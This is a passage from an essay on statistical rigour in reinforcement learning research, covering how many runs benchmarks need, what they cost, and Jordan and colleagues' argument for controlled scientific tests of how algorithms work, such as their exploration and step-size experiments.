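The intervals were also unreliable in small samples. With adversarial weighting, the failure rate was acceptable from roughly ten runs, but only because the intervals were too wide to distinguish much. For uniform weighting, Jordan and colleagues say in the text that more than 100 runs were needed, but the caption of the corresponding plot gives 50. They advise against trusting the bootstrap with fewer than 100 runs per pair.

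Agarwal and colleagues were satisfied with ten runs largely because their test was easier. They checked one algorithm's interval at a time, at the ordinary 95% level. Jordan and colleagues wanted all eight intervals to hold at once, so they split the permitted 5% error among 112 pairs, as in 2020, which gives each interval a nominal confidence of about 99.96%. Only about two of the 10,000 bootstrap resamples fall outside such an interval at each end, and ten runs contain little information about results that extreme. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Martha White and Adam White, two co-authors of the 2024 paper, had recommended using the bootstrap by default for most comparisons and checking the underlying distributions.

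To see how many runs it takes to identify the best algorithm, Jordan and colleagues counted the algorithms whose intervals overlapped with that of the top-ranked one. They concluded that a study with adversarial weights could need 1,000 or more runs per pair, unless one algorithm performs best in every environment. Algorithms with similar performance needed more runs to distinguish, and adding environments reduced the uncertainty.

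A researcher who only wants to know whether one algorithm beats another probably needs fewer than 1,000 runs. Two algorithms' intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference. If two scores are independent and equally uncertain, waiting until their intervals separate takes about twice as many runs as testing the difference. But even 500 runs is far more than most studies use.

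### Cost, and whether small environments are a fair guide

Comparing eight algorithms on 14 environments, with 1,000 runs of each algorithm on each environment, takes 112,000 runs. If each run took a second, one machine would need 31 hours. If each took an hour, it would need nearly 13 years, and 1,000 machines would need almost five days. The 2020 advice was therefore reasonable for gridworlds but impractical for most deep reinforcement learning. In the 2024 paper, Jordan and colleagues say rigorous benchmarking is practical only with thousands of processor cores and algorithms that finish in minutes. They estimate that moving from common practice to 100 runs takes at least 20 to 50 times more computation. Moving from a single run would take 100 times more.

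Small environments and closely matched algorithms may be a poor guide to large-scale work, and Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their results might apply only to the algorithms and environments they chose. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about four runs of each algorithm are enough if the two differ by twice the standard deviation, but nearly 400 are needed if they differ by a fifth of it. Their algorithms also drew hyperparameters at random, which widens the spread of results, so a study with fixed settings may need fewer runs.

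The problem also occurs outside toy tasks. On Atari 100k, where neural networks play 26 video games, medians needed 50 to 100 runs. Agarwal and colleagues doubted that more computing power would solve the problem, since benchmarks grow as computing power does.

More runs also can't fix a poor choice of environment. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared algorithms on two popular versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They used 30 seeds for each. On the OpenAI Gym version, MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the environment, did as well as or better than SAC, which doesn't. On the DeepMind version, SAC made some progress and the other two earned no reward.

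The DeepMind robot has an extra joint, and its episodes continue after it falls over, whereas Gym's end. Voelcker and colleagues removed the early ending from the Gym version to see if it explained the result. MBPO then struggled, but ALM and SAC did about as well as before, so early endings can't be the whole explanation. Running 1,000 seeds could make a researcher almost certain of the ranking on one version of Hopper, but that ranking could still be wrong for the other version.

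### How many runs researchers use now

Two studies from 2026 still use far fewer than 100 runs. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, uses five seeds per task with bootstrap intervals. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses eight seeds on Cart-Pole and Acrobot, which were both in the 2020 study and run quickly. The paper acknowledges that eight is few and that its intervals cover variation between episodes but not between seeds. These two cases are not a survey, but they are consistent with *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Meyer, Ufrecht and colleagues found no consensus on how to validate results statistically and reported that claims of an advantage for quantum methods often rested on too little data.

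*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent learning algorithms, shows how a small sample can mislead. On Mountain Car, a run either solves the task with a return of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. In an early test of one invented algorithm, two of three seeds failed and the average return was −178.6. With ten seeds, eight succeeded and the average was −144.9. If the true success rate is 80%, at least two of three runs would fail about 10% of the time.

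A small sample can also make results look more certain than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a test with 20 seeds in each of eight environments. Three seeds weren't enough to settle the order of the methods. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. On average, the width of the interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds helped little on most tasks, and the main results use ten.

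Papers that use reinforcement learning to train large models report the fewest runs. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), on language-model agents, uses one seed for each main result and two for some additional experiments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), on image generation and editing, repeats its reinforcement learning stage with three seeds and cites the high cost of training as the reason for not reporting full confidence intervals. *What Broke & Why* estimates that confirming a gain of three percentage points in this kind of training takes 44 seeds per configuration. Scoring the same trained model repeatedly can't replace these seeds, because it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

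## The case for testing how algorithms work, 2023 to 2026

More runs can make a ranking reliable without showing why one algorithm outperforms another. A researcher who learns that Sarsa-Parl2 came first on 15 environments still doesn't know which part of the algorithm was responsible, or on what kind of problem it would stop working. This objection was central to Jordan's 2023 dissertation. After moving to the University of Alberta, Jordan developed it in the 2024 paper with Thomas, Bruno Castro da Silva, Adam White and Martha White. They call the computation it requires a significant limitation of benchmarking, but say the primary limitation is that it doesn't explain the results.

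They propose scientific testing, which uses controlled experiments to find out how an algorithm works. The term comes from John Hooker's 1995 article *Testing Heuristics: We Have It All Wrong*, in which he complained that competitive testing shows which optimization algorithm is faster but not why. A scientific test may still measure performance. For example, a researcher might record returns at many step sizes to learn how sensitive an algorithm is to that setting. In another test, the researcher might ignore returns and examine which features a neural network has learned.

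### From replacing benchmarks to supplementing them

The dissertation is more critical of benchmarking than the 2024 paper. In it, Jordan argues that scientific testing can replace benchmarking as the main form of experiment, and that reviewers should feel confident in rejecting papers with only benchmark results or only a few runs. The 2024 paper omits the advice to reviewers. The dissertation also states that benchmarks cannot serve as "primary evidence" that an algorithmic idea is correct, whereas an otherwise similar sentence in the 2024 paper states that they cannot be the "sole evidence".

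Both versions keep a smaller role for benchmarks. Once controlled experiments have shown how an idea works, researchers can use benchmarks to check whether it also works in other settings and on larger problems. These checks can be less rigorous because they support a weaker claim, but researchers should report failures as well as successes. Jordan and colleagues also advise anyone who publishes a benchmark to soften claims about rankings and present the results as examples of what can happen.

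The change isn't complete, since the 2024 paper still includes a proposal to make scientific testing a primary method that would suffice for about 90% of papers. The milder position is easier to defend. Reliable rankings take a lot of computation, but another kind of experiment may not answer the same question. An engineer choosing between two algorithms still needs to know which one performs better on the problem at hand, and an explanation of how each works may not settle that.

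### What researchers published in 2022

Jordan and colleagues surveyed papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, to see how common scientific tests already were. They found 188 papers on reinforcement learning and excluded those whose main contribution was theoretical, which left 144.

| Type of experiment | Papers | Share of the 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 131 | 91% |
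| Ablation (changing settings or removing components) | 73 | 51% |
| Scientific testing | 51 | 35% |
| Qualitative illustration | 49 | 34% |

At least 38 papers contained both benchmarks and scientific tests, so most researchers who ran scientific tests were already combining them with benchmarks, as the 2024 paper recommends.

The 35% figure depends heavily on what counts as scientific testing. The survey counts studies of hyperparameters as ablations, but the main text gives sensitivity to a hyperparameter as an example of scientific testing. If every ablation counted, the share would be at least 51% and could be as high as 86%. Counting them all would be too generous, because many ablations only show that removing a component lowers the score. Still, the survey supports the claim that benchmarks dominate better than it supports the claim that researchers rarely study how their algorithms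 work.

### Three experiments on exploration

Jordan and colleagues demonstrated scientific testing on exploration methods, which help an agent find better actions than those it has already learned. Their environment was a grid of four rooms with two goals. The nearer goal is 10 steps from the start and gives a reward of 5, while the other is 17 steps away and gives a reward of 10, so an agent that finds the nearer one first may settle for it. With probability 1/3, the agent's chosen action is replaced by one of the other three at random.

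The agent learned with Sarsa and chose a random action 2% of the time. The experiments added two exploration methods to this, separately and together. One is a count-based bonus, which changes the reward to

R + β/√n(s, a),

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 5, the bonus is 5 on the first try, 0.5 on the hundredth and 0.05 on the ten-thousandth.

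The other method is a restart rule, which begins each episode in a state that the agent has already visited. It chooses state s with probability

μ(s) = (1/n(s)) / Σ (1/n(s′)),

where n(s) is the number of visits to s and the sum covers all visited states. If the agent has visited three states 1, 4 and 20 times, it starts in them with probabilities of about 77%, 19% and 4%. It never starts in a state that it hasn't yet reached, so it still has to find new states itself.

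Each experiment tested a hypothesis with 100 runs per condition. The first hypothesis was that a larger β makes the agent explore more, as measured by entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its time evenly over many states and actions. Across six values of β from 0 to 5, a larger bonus raised entropy, strongly at first and then less as the bonus shrank. At β = 5 the agent practically ignored the goals until the bonus had faded, and when β was too low the agent got stuck at the nearer goal. The right β therefore depends on the size of the rewards, which suggests looking for a way to adjust it automatically. A benchmark with one hand-tuned β would have shown only whether that value worked.

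Jordan and colleagues also predicted that restarts would make the agent spend more time far from the start. They compared the bonus alone with the bonus plus restarts, using two values of β and four levels of randomness in the agent's moves. With restarts, the agent spent more time in the far room in every condition. This result is less informative because the restart rule partly guarantees it. Once the agent has visited the far room a few times, many episodes begin there, even if it hasn't learned to walk there.

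The last experiment asked whether exploration improves the policy in every state or only in those that the agent often visits. Let v(s) be the expected return from state s under the learned policy, and v*(s) the best possible value for an agent that still takes 2% of its actions at random. The distance from the optimum is

√( Σ (v(s) − v*(s))² ),

summed over all states. The exploration methods, especially those with restarts, produced good policies over more of the grid than plain Sarsa. Restarts did about as well as starting in a state chosen uniformly from the whole grid, which requires knowing all the states in advance.

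Unexpectedly, no method came close to the optimal value function. Jordan and colleagues suspect that the constant step size was part of the cause, but left testing this for later. Their explanation is plausible, because with a constant step size each chance outcome keeps shifting the agent's estimates, and its choice between two similar actions may never settle. The distance doesn't show which states fall short. On a grid with 100 states, a shortfall of 2 in every state gives a distance of 20, and so does a shortfall of 20 in a single state. A map of the shortfalls would help to tell these cases apart.

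### Why large step sizes fail

The dissertation contains a more substantial example, on policy gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy's parameters, θ, to make successful actions more likely. In the simplest version, the agent completes k episodes and then makes the update

θ ← θ + α (1/k) Σ (Gᵢ − b) Ψᵢ,

where α is the step size, Gᵢ is the return of episode i and b is roughly the return that the agent expected. Ψᵢ is the direction in which to change θ to make the actions of that episode more likely. If someone multiplies every reward by ten, the updates become ten times larger, so α has to be ten times smaller to have the same effect.

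Jordan asked what determines how much an update changes the policy, whether existing rules for adapting the step size keep the best step size the same across problems, and what goes wrong when the step size is too large. A typical project would instead add another rule to the many that already exist and benchmark it.

Jordan built two environments for this purpose. In Clock Bandit, the agent chooses among eight actions, and the correct one changes on a fixed cycle. Different versions give constant, rising or falling rewards for successive correct choices. In Figure-8, the agent follows a moving target around a figure eight and receives a reward of 1 per step, so changing the number of loops changes the episode length and the return. Jordan ran each of six update rules 50,000 times on Clock Bandit and 20,000 times on Figure-8, with varying step sizes, and recorded how long each run took to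 reach a set level of performance.

The best step size varied much less between problems for rules that adjust to the spread of Gᵢ − b, the gap between actual and expected returns. A simple rule that divides the step size by the standard deviation of this gap did about as well as more complicated ones. Learning was slow but reliable with step sizes below the best one, but many runs never reached the required level with step sizes just above it. A rule that keeps the best step size only roughly constant will therefore still fail on some problems.

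Jordan hypothesized that large steps make the policy almost deterministic before it has found good actions, after which it rarely tries anything else. If so, larger steps should reduce the policy's entropy faster, failed runs should have lower entropy than successful ones, and performance in failed runs should stall instead of falling. Jordan tested these predictions with 100 runs at each of ten step sizes, for two of the update rules.

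The first two predictions held, although runs with intermediate drops in entropy could succeed or fail. The third held only partly. Many failed runs stalled, but on Figure-8, performance sometimes fell in both successful and failed runs, and some runs ended at the worst possible return. Jordan checked that the parameters weren't growing without limit, then measured how much time each run spent improving, getting worse or stalled. Failed runs were stalled most of the time. Jordan concluded that large steps can also make a policy worse, but that the policy can recover if it keeps exploring.

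This is a stronger demonstration than the grid experiments, because the hypothesis could have failed and Jordan reported the part that did. Jordan varied the step size directly, which gives good evidence that it controls how fast exploration stops. The evidence that lost exploration causes the failures is weaker, because a policy that has settled on bad actions has low entropy whatever made it settle. A direct test would keep the step size large and force the policy to stay random for longer. Jordan discusses methods that do this as possible remedies but didn't run them here. The study also used only simple policies without neural networks.

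### Cost, statistics and larger problems

Jordan and colleagues say that their exploration experiments used less computation than benchmarking. The conditions they describe add up to about 3,300 runs, compared with 112,000 for the eight-algorithm benchmark discussed earlier. Each run lasted 100,000 or 200,000 episodes, compared with 100 for most runs in the 2020 study, but the episodes were short and a desktop computer was enough.

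The step-size study needed far more computation. Its main experiment took 420,000 runs, partly because Jordan tested seven values of k, and Jordan acknowledges that it would have been less thorough without a computer cluster. Jordan warns that a study with one value assumes the others would behave the same way. The exploration experiments don't meet this standard, because they use a single rate of random actions. The 2024 paper asserts without a test that the main effects don't depend on that rate.

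So scientific testing can require a lot of computation, and Jordan and colleagues concede that its results aren't always easier to analyze statistically. But they argue that researchers can choose a question that suits the computation available. A study of one mechanism may need only one environment and two conditions, whereas a general ranking needs many algorithms and environments. Scientific testing also takes more of the researcher's time, because a good controlled experiment can be as hard to design as a new algorithm.

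They also suggest a design for researchers who can do only one full run. The researcher pauses the run, saves its state, switches the exploration method, lets the agent learn briefly, and measures the effect. The researcher then restores the saved state and tries another method. This compares several methods using little more compute than one run. But all the comparisons share one training history, so the researcher can't tell whether another seed would give the same result. The suggested measure, distance from the optimal value function, also can't be computed on most large problems because the optimal value function is unknown. A researcher would need a substitute, such as the number of new states reached.

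Another objection is that lessons from a small grid may not apply to larger problems. The count-based bonus needs exact counts, but an agent that sees camera images may never see the same image twice, so a neural network has to estimate how new each state is. Jordan and colleagues would test separately whether the network's estimates are good enough to produce useful bonuses. Unlike a benchmark score, this test would show whether a failure came from the exploration method or from the network. They didn't run such a test, so it remains a hypothesis that the grid results apply to larger problems.

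A small experiment on Mountain Car gives the restart idea some support outside the grid. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) trained PPO and regularly restarted it in random states during the first 2 million steps. It learned a better policy than ordinary PPO and still performed better after the restarts stopped. However, they had chosen restart states fairly close to the goal, whereas the rule in the 2024 paper has to find useful states without that help.

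### How later work has used the argument

Castro (2025), a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the clearest endorsement in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. Castro cites the call for scientific testing and agrees that the field should focus less on performance and more on understanding, but gives benchmarks a larger role than Jordan and colleagues do, using them to study algorithms as well as to check them. Castro considers Atari games useful for this, even though agents already score very highly on them, because researchers know the games well and people outside the field designed them.

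Castro's experiments show how much an Atari score depends on details that papers often omit. For example, a researcher can end an episode when the player loses a life or only when the game is over. This choice greatly changed the results of DQN, the algorithm that first made Atari popular as a benchmark. Two widely used software libraries end the episode at a lost life by default, and two others don't. The ranking of DQN and a later algorithm, Rainbow, also depended on which games Castro included. These comparisons used only five runs per game.

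Castro therefore recommends analyzing each game separately and relying less on overall scores. This is a change of emphasis for Castro, who co-authored the 2021 paper that proposed the interquartile mean. It also departs from the Amherst group's 2020 effort to produce one trustworthy overall score. Castro expects insights from such studies to apply to training language models too, but offers no experiment to support this.

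Other work on experimental design comes from the Alberta group. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide by Andrew Patterson, Samuel Neumann, Martha White and Adam White, cites both the 2020 and 2024 papers, but the shared authorship means that it is not independent support. Castro draws on the guide for the principle that the scientific question should determine how long an experiment runs.

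The Whites and four colleagues applied similar thinking to continual learning, in which an agent is supposed to keep learning indefinitely. In *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi et al., 2025), they object to choosing hyperparameters by testing them over the agent's whole lifetime. All the algorithms they tested did equally well when tuned this way, but recent algorithms designed for continual learning beat the standard ones when tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime. A performance comparison can thus be informative if its tuning rules fit the question. This supports the Thomas group's older complaint about tuning more than its newer one about benchmarks.

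Vandergrift and colleagues ask researchers to state what they are using a simulator for. Some want the best solution to the simulated problem, such as a strong Go player. Others use the simulator as a stand-in for a real setting, such as a water treatment plant, where the agent has to learn while its mistakes have real consequences. In one of their experiments, PPO found a good policy and then got much worse as training continued. Someone who only wants to solve the simulated problem could save the good policy and call the run a success, but in a real plant the later decline would be a failure.

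The distinction also limits where the exploration results apply. Vandergrift and colleagues treat restarting an agent in a chosen state as possible only in a simulator, since nobody can instantly return a real plant to an earlier condition. By that standard, the restart rule from the 2024 paper can help researchers solve simulators, but an agent learning in a real plant can't use it. Such an agent could use the count-based bonus, although trying unfamiliar actions in a real plant could be dangerous.
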